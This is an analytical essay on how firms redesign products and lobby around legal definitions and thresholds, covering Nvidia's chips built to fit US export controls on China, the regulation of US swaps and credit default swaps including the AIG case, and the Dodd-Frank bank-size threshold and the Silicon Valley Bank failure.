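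The H20 was much better at running trained models than its score suggests. The 2023 formula measures neither memory nor the speed of transfers between chips, so Nvidia restored the full 900 gigabytes per second between chips and gave the H20 faster memory than the H100 (4,000 gigabytes per second against 3,350). A language model has to read its parameters from memory to produce each fragment of text. If they fill 70 gigabytes, the H20 can read them at most 57 times a second and the H100 at most 48, so a single user could get answers faster from the H20. The advantage shrinks when a company serves many users at once, because calculation then limits the speed.

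In December 2023 the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, told a defence conference that if companies redesigned a chip to get around a particular limit and it could still do AI, she would control it the very next day. The H20 stayed outside the controls for more than a year after that.

### The gaming card

The 2023 rule also covered a gaming card. The Bureau had tried to prevent this by exempting chips that were neither designed nor marketed for data centres, but only if they scored below 4,800. Nvidia's best gaming card, the RTX 4090, scores about 5,300, higher than the A100. Nvidia could have notified the Bureau and waited for an answer, but instead it soon released the RTX 4090 D for China, with about a tenth fewer processing cores and a score of about 4,700.

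| Chip | Total processing performance | Density | Speed to other chips (GB/s) | 2022 definition | 2023 definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Caught | Caught |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | Outside | Caught |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 19 | 900 | Caught | Caught |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 19 | 400 | Outside | Caught |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Outside | Outside |
| RTX 4090 | About 5,300 | 8.7 | No fast link | Outside | Caught |
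| RTX 4090 D | About 4,700 | 7.7 | No fast link | Outside | Outside |

The RTX 4090 is a good but imperfect example of over-inclusion. It has far less memory than a data-centre chip and no fast link to other chips, so nobody would choose it to train a leading model. But a university group or a small company could still do useful AI work on a few of them, and the density threshold was meant to stop buyers from buying large numbers of smaller chips. Although the 2022 transfer-speed condition failed to restrict the H800, it had kept gaming cards out of the controls without any exemption.

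A fixed limit on chips catches more ordinary products over time as hardware improves. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as its reason for the exemption, and asked for suggestions on refining the exemption. A compute threshold for AI models, by contrast, misses more models as training gets cheaper.

Two parts of the definition depend on what the seller writes. Whether a chip is for data centres depends partly on its marketing, as the classification of a hiring tool does in the EU. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security measured a chip's performance by the highest value its manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. Customers also read these documents, so a manufacturer that understated its chip's performance would lose sales, which reduces the risk of evasion.

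### Who set the measures

The Bureau issued the 2022 rule without first asking for public comments, citing urgency, though it consulted its technical advisory committees, which include industry experts. Thea Kendler, the official in charge of export administration, gave a public briefing when the rule was formally published and mentioned more than 100 questions submitted in advance (Kendler, 2022).

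The Bureau then received 43 comments on 78 topics and published a summary of them without naming the writers. Several were about the arithmetic. Commenters pointed out that the industry had no agreed meaning for "operations", so two engineers could score the same chip differently, and one asked whether the wording covered any kind of data processing. The Bureau agreed, and worked with its Information Systems Technical Advisory Committee on the new formula. It had considered writing a manual for exporters but decided a simpler definition would be better.

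Industry therefore helped write the measure that ended sales of the A800 and H800. The committee's members knew how to count operations, and the Bureau used that knowledge to cover more chips. The firms' commercial arguments had less influence. Commenters warned that small companies would stop lawful exports out of caution, that Chinese and other foreign suppliers would fill the gap, and that manufacturers abroad would redesign their products to avoid American parts. One asked for an exemption for civilian computers containing a single controlled chip. The Bureau refused because anyone could then export the chip by putting it inside another product.

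Commenters also argued that the United States would struggle to keep its lead if it acted alone and alienated its trading partners. The 2022 chip controls were unilateral. The Bureau replied that it would propose them to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of some 40 countries that coordinate export controls, and that it had considered discussions with allies.

### From the H20 to the H200

In December 2024 the Bureau also restricted the fast memory stacks that sit beside AI processors, using another density measure. According to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025), the limit was 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, and every stack then in production exceeded it. But the rule covered only memory sold separately, so it did not apply to the H20, which came with its memory already attached.

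In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. Nvidia told its investors that the requirement also covered any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or its speed in exchanging data. The requirement was close to what Raimondo had threatened, and harder to evade than a formula, since the government could name the next chip in another letter. It lasted three months, until the administration assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*.

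On 8 December 2025 President Trump went further and announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, and AMD its MI325X, in return for a 25% fee to the government, according to JD Supra. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory, and has the same score of about 15,800, over three times the limit that the H20 was built to stay far below.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put the decision into law on 15 January. Chips above the 2023 limits still need a licence, but the Bureau now reviews applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip scores below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The MI325X scores about 20,900 and has a bandwidth of 6,000. The government had set the new limit to fit the companies' chips, after three years in which Nvidia had designed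 its chips around the rules. The Bureau issued the rule without a comment period, so outsiders had no chance to ask why the figure was 21,000.

Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in the bureau's press release that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen the American technology ecosystem. The argument is that Chinese developers who build on American chips are less likely to make Huawei and other Chinese suppliers successful. This is a serious argument about what the policy should be, but it gives no reason to think that a chip scoring 15,800 had become less useful to the Chinese military than one scoring 4,800 was in 2022, except that the best American chips had since moved further ahead.

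The January conditions were better designed to prevent evasion than the earlier rules. An independent American laboratory must test samples from each shipment, so regulators no longer have to rely on the manufacturer's specifications. The exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since its launch. Shipments of any chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, so a chip made only for China can't be shipped there at all.

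In July 2026 Kessler told Congress that only a very small quantity of H200s had reached China, as Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people, that Kessler had meanwhile pressed staff to speed up approvals. By then Beijing's controls were limiting shipments more than Washington's. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, describes the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent that August. The US was understood to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside mainland China.

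On 17 November Nvidia's acting chief executive, Colette Kress, said that the company would stop selling the H200 in China, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), although the Bureau still permitted the sales.

### What the fitted chips cost the policy

The transfer-speed gap lasted about 13 months, from October 2022 to November 2023. When commenters asked for a longer delay before the first rule took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security answered that even six months would have given Chinese buyers substantial time to stockpile. By that reasoning, 13 months of A800 and H800 sales did considerable damage. The revision stopped new sales but did not affect chips already in Chinese data centres, and DeepSeek released V3, trained on H800s, more than a year after the new rule.

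The H20 was much weaker for training than the earlier A800. The A800 had a third less transfer speed than the chip it was based on but the same calculating power, whereas the H20 had about 85% less calculating power. The 2023 revision therefore achieved most of its purpose. But it did little to restrict the use of chips for running models, a gap that has grown more important as companies use more of their chips to run AI agents.

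Restricting the chips designed to fit under the limits also made other routes more attractive. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* explains that a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent time on one in another country. A commenter had warned about this after the 2022 rule, and the Bureau replied in 2023 that it shared the concern and was still considering what to do. From November 2023 it required licences for exports of the strongest chips to Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they were, and it had to reaffirm this in 2026 after exporters asked whether the requirement still applied, according to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*. But the requirement covered only companies that bought chips, not those that rented them from, say, a Malaysian data centre, because renting involves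 no export.

The Bureau acted on renting on 16 November 2026, about three years after acknowledging the problem. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the interim rule requires data centres and chip exporters to investigate who owns or controls their customers. It also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where officials saw a raised risk of diversion, and gives companies with sales in progress 90 days to obtain them. Chip designers can't get round these provisions by changing a specification, but a customer may be able to by setting up a new holding company, which is probably why the due diligence extends to indirect ownership.

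Smuggling breaks the rule instead of staying outside it. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, that is around a million chips, or ten times the largest allowance that ByteDance or Tencent is thought to have had. The estimate comes from one firm's data and is hard to verify. If it is even half right, Chinese companies have obtained far more restricted computing power by breaking the rule than they received under the H200 licences.

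## What counts as a swap: US derivatives law since 2000

A financial contract, unlike a chip, consists of words, so a bank's lawyers can sometimes move it into another legal category by changing a clause. The category matters in the United States because separate agencies regulate futures, securities and insurance. For about a decade after 2000, most privately negotiated derivatives (contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the price of oil) largely escaped all three kinds of regulation.

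### Swaps and credit default swaps

In a typical swap, two parties agree to exchange payments that depend on some rate or price. Suppose a company has borrowed $10 million at an interest rate that moves with the market. It agrees to pay a bank 5% a year on $10 million in exchange for the market rate on the same sum. If the market rate is 7%, the bank pays the company the difference, $200,000, which offsets the higher interest on the loan. If the rate is 4%, the company pays the bank $100,000. The $10 million, called the notional amount, never changes hands, so notional totals are much larger than the money at stake. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal agency that regulates futures, noted in *Over-the-Counter Derivatives* (1998) that interest-rate and currency contracts with a notional value of $28.7 trillion had a market value of about $860 billion.

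A credit default swap works more like insurance on a loan. The seller collects a regular fee and promises to pay if a borrower defaults, goes bankrupt or reorganises its debts. Suppose a bank owns $10 million of a company's bonds and buys a swap on them. If the company fails and the bonds fall to $4 million, the seller pays the bank $6 million. A speculator who owns none of the bonds can buy the same contract and collect the same $6 million. In *Testimony to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, New York's former insurance superintendent, Dinallo (2010), called the speculator's kind of swap "naked" and compared it to betting on a horse.

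### The question the CFTC asked in 1998

A futures contract fixes a price today for a sale at a later date. Since 1974, federal law had allowed most futures to trade only on exchanges the CFTC approved. In *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)*, a guide for Congress, Jickling (2003) thought a plain reading of that law also covered swaps, because swaps serve the same purposes as futures. If a court had agreed, trillions of dollars in swaps might have become unenforceable.

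The CFTC dealt with most of this risk in 1993 by exempting swaps that large parties negotiated individually and did not trade on anything like an exchange. But Congress had banned futures on the shares or bonds of a single company, and the CFTC could not make exceptions to that ban. A credit default swap on one company's bonds would therefore have been illegal if it counted as a future.

In May 1998 the CFTC, under its chair Brooksley Born, asked for public comment on whether the 1993 exemption still suited the market. Contracts were becoming more standardised, and less sophisticated customers were buying them. The agency asked whether dealers should have to register, hold capital and report their trades. It said it had "no preconceived result in mind" and that any new restrictions would apply only to later contracts.

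The Treasury Secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) announced their "grave concerns" the same day, according to POGO's *How Clinton Team Thwarted Effort to Regulate Derivatives*. The Treasury then drafted a bill to stop the CFTC from acting. In *Testimony of Brooksley Born*, Born (1998) urged senators to consider the bill very carefully, but Congress limited the agency's power to write swap rules until the following March.

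Born's opponents had a reasonable legal point. Merely asking whether swaps needed futures-style regulation suggested that some might be futures, and credit swaps would have been illegal if they were. Congress could have declared existing contracts valid and still let the CFTC collect the information it had asked for, but the 1998 law protected the contracts and limited the agency.

### The Working Group and the dealers

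Congress asked the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, made up of the heads of the same four agencies, for a permanent answer. By the time the group reported in November 1999, William Rainer had succeeded Born as the CFTC's chair. In *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999), the group unanimously recommended excluding swaps between sophisticated parties from futures law. It argued that such parties don't need the protections that small investors do, that traders could hardly manipulate interest rates through swaps, and that most dealers were already under some federal supervision. It found "no compelling evidence of problems" that would justify regulation. The Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, supported the report's conclusions.

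The group's exclusion would not have covered contracts on commodities with finite supplies, such as metals and farm products, because traders had tried to corner those markets before. The CFTC could still have exempted particular contracts, as it had done for some energy products in 1993.

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA) represented the firms with the most to gain. Its chief executive, Pickel (2005), later told senators that its more than 600 members included the world's leading swap dealers and many of their customers. Dealers had asked Congress for a clear exclusion from futures law, while futures exchanges had complained for at least five years that the CFTC's rules were driving business elsewhere, according to Mondaq's *Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*. Congress gave something to both groups. *Analysis of Commodity Exchange Act Legislation* (2001),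 a memo for ISDA's members, set out their new exclusions from futures law and explained that swaps outside the retail market were not securities either.

The dealers got most of what they wanted, but four regulators had recommended nearly all of it, so this is a weaker case of regulatory capture than it looks in hindsight, unless the regulators themselves had adopted the industry's view. GlobalCapital's *Special Supplement* quotes Senator Richard Lugar, who chaired the Agriculture Committee, as saying that the CFTC's 1998 questions made the demand for legal certainty acute.

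### The 2000 act and the energy exemption

The Commodity Futures Modernization Act divided the things a derivative can be based on into three groups. Financial products and rates became "excluded", so the CFTC had no authority over private contracts on them between financial institutions, large businesses and people with more than $10 million in assets. Contracts on farm products stayed on regulated exchanges. Everything else, mainly energy and metals, became "exempt", so the same parties could trade contracts on it privately, subject only to certain rules against fraud and manipulation. Congress also took these swaps out of the legal definition of a security, leaving the SEC with power only over fraud, and overrode state gambling laws that might have voided them.

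The energy provision went further than the regulators had advised. They would have let the CFTC decide which energy contracts to exempt, but Congress wrote the exemption into the statute and allowed the contracts to trade on electronic markets under light oversight. The Working Group still strongly supported the final text in a letter that Senator Sarbanes placed in the Congressional Record (2001).

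Enron, which traded gas and electricity contracts online, lobbied for the exemption, and critics later called it the "Enron loophole". The name is a little misleading, because Enron collapsed through accounting fraud in 2001 and the exemption did more harm afterwards. In 2006 the regulated exchange told the hedge fund Amaranth to reduce its huge bets on natural gas, and Amaranth moved much of its position to an exempt electronic market run by IntercontinentalExchange (ICE). Amaranth lost about $6 billion. Congress narrowed the exemption in 2008.

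The Senate never voted on its own version of the 2000 act. The House passed a bill in October, but negotiators did not introduce the final text until 14 December. Congress then attached it to a large spending bill, which President Clinton signed on 21 December.

### When a credit default swap is not insurance

State insurance law was the remaining obstacle to the growth of the credit default swap market. If these swaps had counted as insurance, their sellers would have needed licences and reserves.

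In response to a 2000 inquiry, lawyers at the New York Insurance Department said that a credit default swap was not insurance if it paid out whether or not the buyer had lost anything. They reasoned that "such payment is not dependent on the buyer having suffered a loss", according to the opinion as reproduced in the blog post *CDS Are Not Insurance Contracts* (2012).

Dinallo, who took over the department in 2007, called this a "very carefully crafted question". In his view the question covered only naked swaps, and the market wrongly took the answer to cover every kind. But the opinion depends on the terms of the contract, and a bank that owns the bonds can hold a swap with the same terms as a speculator's. Read literally, the opinion let any seller avoid insurance law by leaving out the requirement to prove a loss, which is the sort of redrafting that McBarnet called creative compliance.

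New York reversed its position on 22 September 2008, announcing that from January it would regulate swaps as insurance if the buyer owned the bonds (PropertyCasualty360's *Some Credit Default Swaps to Get New York Regulation* (2008)). It then postponed the plan at the request of federal regulators. In 2010 Congress barred states from regulating swaps as insurance.

By the end of 2000, then, three definitions excluded the same contract.

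| Law | Why a typical credit default swap fell outside | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Futures | A private contract between large parties, based on a financial product | Congress |
| Securities | Congress removed it from the definition of a security | Congress |
| Insurance | The seller pays whether or not the buyer has lost money | New York Insurance Department |

### How much of AIG's failure the definitions explain

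AIG was a large insurance group, but it sold credit default swaps through a separate unit, AIG Financial Products, which did much of its business in London. By 2008 the unit had derivatives with a notional value of about $2.7 trillion, including some $440 billion of credit default swaps.

European banks had bought about $307 billion of those swaps, largely because the protection let them hold less capital against their own assets. AIG earned $156 million on these swaps in the first half of 2008, or roughly $1 a year for every $1,000 it covered. The damage came from a smaller group of swaps, which gave AIG about $79 billion of exposure to mortgage-related securities, according to ThinkAdvisor (2011). By the end of the year, AIG had lost almost $30 billion on the swaps it had sold to Wall Street firms.

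AIG had promised to hand over cash collateral if those securities fell in value or if its own credit rating dropped. When rating agencies downgraded it on 15 September 2008, its customers demanded cash that neither the unit nor the parent company had. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion to support AIG.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, considered the definitions very important. According to Insurance Journal's *What the Financial Crisis Commission Concluded About AIG's Failure* (2011), the commission concluded that insurance regulation would have forced AIG to keep adequate reserves, barred it from promising collateral and stopped it from selling to speculators. The commission's Democratic majority reached these conclusions, and the Republican members dissented.

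The argument about reserves is fairly weak. New York required bond insurers to build up reserves of 0.55% to 2.5% of the amounts they guaranteed, or half their yearly premiums if that was more. At the highest rate, $79 billion of exposure would have required about $2 billion in reserves, while losses were almost $30 billion. The bond insurers followed New York's rules, and credit default swaps still got them into serious trouble.

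The ban on promising collateral would have mattered more. Under it, AIG would have had to pay only as bonds defaulted, probably over several years, instead of finding billions of dollars within days. It would probably also have sold fewer swaps, since customers chose it partly for its generous collateral terms, which bond insurers refused to offer.

But AIG did have a regulator, because its purchase of a small savings and loan company in 1999 made the Office of Thrift Supervision responsible for the whole group. The agency admitted to Congress that this included Financial Products. None of the three definitions stopped it from asking how the unit would pay its customers. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that regulators generally "had ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". The Office of Thrift Supervision had also endorsed the Working Group's report, which said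 that most swap dealers were already under supervision.

AIG was also losing money in a business that state regulators could see. It lent out securities that belonged to its insurance companies and invested much of the cash it received in mortgage bonds. An official who listed AIG's problems in August 2008 put losses from this lending first, according to the commission's chapter on AIG. Between 12 and 30 September, borrowers returned securities and demanded about $24 billion back. Dinallo argued that the lending programme would have wound down quietly if the swaps had not started a panic. He had his own department's record to defend, but regulators had reduced the programme from $76 billion to $58 billion before the panic began.

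The definitions therefore probably had more effect on the size of AIG's swap business and the terms it could offer than on its decision to take the risk. They also reflect a mistake about who needed protecting. The Working Group had asked whether swap buyers could look after themselves. AIG's buyers were sophisticated banks, but the government still rescued AIG, largely because its failure could have brought down those banks and many others.

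The regulators had expected clearing houses to reduce that danger. A clearing house stands between buyer and seller and shares out the loss if either fails. The 2000 act allowed clearing houses for swaps but did not require anyone to use them. Two years later, Jickling found that the old system of private dealing had hardly changed.

### The $8 billion line and the currency carve-out

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 brought swaps back under regulation. Congress gave the SEC authority over swaps based on single securities and the CFTC authority over the rest. Most standard contracts must go through a clearing house. Dealers must register, report their trades, and meet standards for capital and collateral. Whether a firm has these duties depends on whether it counts as a "swap dealer", and Congress told the CFTC to exempt firms that do only a little dealing.

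In 2010 the CFTC proposed to set the swap dealer threshold at $100 million of swap dealing over 12 months. The final rule, issued in 2012, set it at $8 billion (Markets Media's *CFTC Raises Swap Dealer Threshold*). Energy companies and smaller banks had objected that the low figure would treat them like Wall Street dealers for arranging a few hedges for customers. The threshold was supposed to drop later to $3 billion, as Cleary Gottlieb's *CFTC Adopts Permanent $8 Billion Swap Dealer De Minimis Threshold* explains, but the CFTC cancelled the drop in 2018.

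The 80-fold increase was partly a victory for the industry, but by 2018 the CFTC had good data to defend it. According to A&O Shearman, the agency calculated that the $8 billion threshold covered about 98% of swap transactions, and that a $3 billion threshold would add only a few more while probably making swaps harder to trade. Dealing is so concentrated in a few large banks that the exact threshold makes little difference to the share of transactions covered. In his *Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz Regarding the De Minimis Exception* (2018), Berkovitz said he supported the figure because of extensive data analysis. A seller like AIG would also have exceeded the threshold, since at $8 billion a year it would have needed 55 years to build a $440 billion book.

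The threshold still has a weakness because it is based on notional amounts. A firm that arranges $9 billion of short-term interest-rate swaps for farmers exceeds it, while a firm that sells $7 billion of protection on risky bonds may fall below it, even though the second firm could lose far more. The Working Group wrote in 1999 that a swap's notional amount measures neither its value nor its risk.

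Congress also let the Treasury Secretary decide whether certain currency contracts count as swaps for most purposes. In a foreign-exchange swap, two parties exchange currencies and agree to reverse the exchange later at a price fixed at the start. In 2012 the Treasury exempted these contracts, and the simpler forward contracts that involve a single later exchange, from most of the new rules, though dealers must still report them. It argued that the contracts are mostly short, that both sides know from the start what they will pay, and that banks already had a reliable system for settling them. The contracts do differ in these ways from a credit default swap, whose seller may owe nothing or a very large sum. But the Treasury already had a firm position on the question. It had wanted currency trading outside the CFTC's reach since 1974, when it persuaded Congress to exclude most of it.

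### Swaps that became futures overnight

Energy traders who held swaps at ICE on Friday 12 October 2012 held futures when trading resumed on Monday. In *Futurisation worries end-users of OTC energy derivatives*, Osipovich counted some 800 contracts that changed category. The rival exchange operator CME began letting customers trade some 500 of its energy swaps as futures that Monday.

New swap rules had been due that week. In *Brokers lift the lid on swaps-to-futures confusion at Ice*, Rennison describes the new futures as insulated from those rules, with exactly the same collateral requirements as the swaps they replaced. ICE's announcement (2012) said that customers wanted the regulatory certainty of futures markets. Futures also suited customers because they don't count towards the $8 billion threshold for dealer status, so an energy company could keep trading without getting closer to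 it.

The CFTC approved the transfer of open positions in its *Order of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission* (2012), even though this looks like pure relabelling and Dodd-Frank contains a general clause against evasion. The agency had sensible grounds. Congress wanted derivatives traded on regulated exchanges and backed by clearing houses, as futures are. The CFTC also regulates futures, under rules that are older and in some ways stricter than those for swaps. ICE's contracts already used a clearing house, so the change made little difference to customers' safety. It may have mainly hurt companies that needed tailored contracts. Osipovich reports that some feared the switch would make it harder for them to hedge.

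### Seventy lines out of 85

Dodd-Frank's push-out rule required banks to move certain derivatives into separate affiliates that had no federal deposit insurance and were less likely to receive a bailout. The rule listed the swaps a bank could keep, so adding to that list would make the rule cover fewer swaps.

In May 2013 the House Financial Services Committee approved a bill, H.R. 992, that did so, over the Treasury's objections. The New York Times then reported that Citigroup's recommendations appeared in more than 70 of the bill's 85 lines. Legislators had copied two paragraphs nearly word for word from a draft by Citigroup and other banks (Americans for Financial Reform's *AFR in the News* (2013)). By one account they had changed only two words, making both plural. Mother Jones' *House Passes Bill Written by Citigroup Lobbyists* (2013) published the bank's draft.

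Daniel Kildee, a Michigan Democrat, voted for the bill in committee but later changed his vote. He told New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) that members should not have to learn from a newspaper that a bill "was actually written by one of the interests affected by it". The House passed the bill that October, with 70 Democrats voting for it and 119 against, according to MapLight's *Democrats Voting for Derivatives Bill Receive More Money From Citigroup* (2013). The bill seemed unlikely to pass the Senate, but in December 2014 negotiators put the change into a year-end spending law, as their predecessors had done with the 2000 act. ISDA's lobbyists reported working on both the bill and the spending provision, according to ProPublica.

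Citigroup defended the change in American Banker's *Battle over Swaps Repeal Continues as TRIA Extension Falters*, arguing that pushing derivatives into less regulated markets "is likely to increase, not decrease, systemic risk", and that the new wording still pushed out the riskiest types while letting banks serve farmers and energy companies. Regulators with no stake in Citigroup had made much the same argument in 2010, when Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Sheila Bair, who ran the deposit insurance agency, warned Congress that moving derivatives out of banks could make the financial system less safe. AIG Financial Products, for example, had sold derivatives from outside any bank.

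Thomas Hoenig, vice chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation by 2014, thought the original rule should stay. The best argument for his side is that federal deposit insurance acts as a subsidy, because it lets a bank borrow more cheaply than an independent dealer can. Letting the bank keep its swaps therefore encourages it to do more of them and exposes taxpayers more to the losses. Economists could reasonably disagree about which danger is larger.

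The 70 lines prove where the wording came from but do not settle that disagreement. They also show that the people voting lacked a fact they would have wanted. If the committee had published the source of the draft, its members could have asked Bernanke and Hoenig about the same paragraphs in public before voting.

### Companies that want to sell swaps

Since Dodd-Frank, some businesses have tried to get their products classified as swaps. The act's definition covers a payment that depends on an event "associated with a potential financial, economic, or commercial consequence". Kalshi, an exchange that the CFTC regulates, sells contracts that pay out if, for example, a particular team wins a match. If these contracts are swaps, the CFTC has exclusive authority over them and states can't apply their gambling laws.

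In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held in *KalshiEX, LLC v. Assad* (2026) that Kalshi's sports contracts were bets and probably not swaps, so Nevada could enforce its gambling rules. The Sixth Circuit ruled for Ohio and Tennessee in September in *KalshiEX LLC v. Schuler* (2026). The Third Circuit had already sided with Kalshi, and Gayed (2026), in *Two Circuits Just Disagreed About What a Swap Is*, expects the split to reach the Supreme Court.

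Kalshi's reading would also make a $20 bet at a Las Vegas sportsbook a swap, because the bet pays out on the result of a match, and Dodd-Frank makes it unlawful for ordinary people to buy swaps anywhere except a regulated exchange. In October the CFTC issued a rule, effective at once, that takes licensed sportsbooks' bets out of the swap definition, and proposed another that would add event contracts to it (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). Under the two rules, two people could stake $20 on the same team to win the same match, and only the one who used Kalshi would own a swap.

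## How large a bank must be: the US thresholds and Silicon Valley Bank

The Dodd-Frank Act also contains definitions that leave much less room for legal dispute. One of them covered any bank holding company (the parent company of one or more banks) with at least $50 billion in total assets, which are mostly loans, bonds and cash. Like the $500 million revenue threshold in California's SB 53, this definition used a company's size as a stand-in for the harm the company could do.

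Companies above the threshold had to meet "enhanced prudential standards". These covered capital, which absorbs losses, and liquidity, the supply of cash and easily sold bonds. The companies also had to plan for their orderly bankruptcy, and regulators ran stress tests on them, which estimate a bank's losses in an imagined crisis.

### Why $50 billion

Nobody in Congress seems to have given a reason for the number. At a March 2015 hearing, printed in the Senate Banking Committee's *Examining the Regulatory Regime for Regional Banks* (2016), Richard Shelby, the committee's Republican chairman, complained that no legislator or regulator had properly explained it in five years. There may be no natural place to draw the line. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Systemic Risk Regulation* (2017) notes that each bank is only slightly larger than the next and that banks differ in many ways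 besides size. Even the 12-indicator score that regulators use to identify the most important global banks has no obvious cut-off.

Past failures did suggest a rough range. At a hearing five days earlier, the Senate Banking Committee discussed IndyMac and Continental Illinois. IndyMac had $30 billion in assets, and its failure in 2008 cost the deposit insurance fund about $12 billion. Continental Illinois had $40 billion, and its failure in 1984 gave rise to the phrase "too big to fail". National City had $140 billion when it got into trouble in 2007, and its sale to a rival took $7 billion of public money. Daniel Tarullo, a Federal Reserve governor, told the senators that "lines do have to be drawn" somewhere.

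The MIT economist Simon Johnson argued that critics had misread the law. Congress had told the Federal Reserve to make the standards stricter as banks became larger, riskier and more complex, and had never called every $50 billion bank a danger to the financial system. The Federal Reserve had already sorted the banks above $50 billion into three groups.

### The regional banks' case

The banks mainly objected to the cutoff itself. Kini (2015) told a House committee that no evidence suggested a company with $49 billion in assets suddenly became important to the whole financial system at $51 billion. Deron Smithy, the treasurer of Regions Bank in Alabama, told the Senate hearing on behalf of a coalition of regional lenders that the cutoff imposed extra costs on banks regardless of their business model or complexity.

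Oliver Ireland, a former Federal Reserve lawyer, had better evidence. He cited a study by the Office of Financial Research, a Treasury body, in which the risk that banks with more than $50 billion in assets posed to the financial system varied by a factor of more than 100. He wanted regulators to score banks on size, complexity and links to other institutions, and to be able to revise the method.

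Regulators partly agreed. Tarullo said that stress-testing banks with $50 billion to $100 billion took the banks and the Federal Reserve a great deal of work, while the safety benefit seemed "rather limited". He was open to a $100 billion threshold for those tests because the law left him little room to vary their requirements. Thomas Curry, who supervised national banks, thought the $50 billion threshold might lead regulators to treat some banks as riskier than they were. Martin Gruenberg, who ran the deposit insurance agency, thought it generally did not.

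Johnson replied that total assets can also understate a bank's importance. He examined the ten holding companies that had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets at the end of 2013. Four had more than $100 billion in total exposure, which also counts commitments such as unused credit card limits and derivatives, and two more came close. Another two belonged to foreign banks that had recently failed stress tests. That left Huntington and Zions, and Zions had barely passed its latest test. If he was right, a $100 billion threshold would have exempted very few banks that had been wrongly covered.

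Greg Becker, the chief executive of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), asked for much more than Tarullo had considered. SVB served technology companies and their investors, and he expected it to reach $50 billion soon. In a written statement to the Senate committee, he proposed raising the threshold for the enhanced standards to $250 billion. According to Fortune (2023), he warned that the existing threshold would "stifle our ability to provide credit to our clients" and said that SVB posed no systemic risk. The bank spent more than half a million dollars on federal lobbying over the next three years, according to The Lever (2023).

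### What Congress and the Federal Reserve changed

In May 2018 President Trump signed the Economic Growth, Regulatory Relief, and Consumer Protection Act, which 50 Republican and 17 Democratic senators had supported. It raised the threshold at which the standards applied automatically from $50 billion to $250 billion in assets. The Federal Reserve could still apply any of the standards to a bank with between $100 billion and $250 billion if it judged them appropriate for financial stability or for the bank's own safety.

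Becker got the threshold he had asked for, but it applied to every regional bank, and many others had lobbied too, so SVB's influence on the result is hard to isolate. Congress also left important choices to the Federal Reserve, which in October 2019 divided large banks into four categories. SVB entered the lowest, Category IV, when it passed $100 billion in assets. The table is based on the Federal Reserve's later comparison of the rules for a bank like SVB.

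| Requirement | Under the earlier rules | In March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| First stress test by the Federal Reserve | 2020 | Due in 2024 |
| Stress tests run by the bank itself | Twice a year | None |
| Internal liquidity stress tests | Monthly | Quarterly |
| Standard liquidity test | Full version | None yet |
| Paper losses on bonds the bank might sell | Reduce its capital | Bank may leave them out |
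| Bankruptcy plan for the parent company | Required | Not required |

At least one entry in the middle column depended on more than the $50 billion threshold. Under the earlier rules, the full liquidity test applied to banks with either $250 billion in assets or $10 billion in foreign exposure. SVB never reached the first figure but passed the second in 2020. A bank of the same size with less than $10 billion in foreign exposure would have faced only a reduced version of the test.

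### Two days in March 2023

SVB's total assets rose from $69.9 billion at the end of 2019 to $208.6 billion two years later, as technology companies raised money and deposited it. The bank put much of the money into long-term bonds, whose value fell when interest rates rose in 2022. More than 90% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had a strong reason to withdraw them if the bank seemed to be in trouble.

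On 8 March 2023 SVB announced that it had sold bonds at a $1.8 billion loss and needed to raise more capital. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on 10 March. Regulators closed the bank that morning, when it had about $209 billion in assets. Becker had told the Senate that a bank like his posed no systemic risk. Regulators nevertheless invoked an exception for systemic risk to protect depositors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174*.

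In its review that April, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's directors and managers first. Its *Executive Summary* also lists three failings by the Federal Reserve itself: supervisors underestimated the bank's weaknesses, they were slow to make it fix the ones they found, and looser rules and attitudes after 2018 hindered them.

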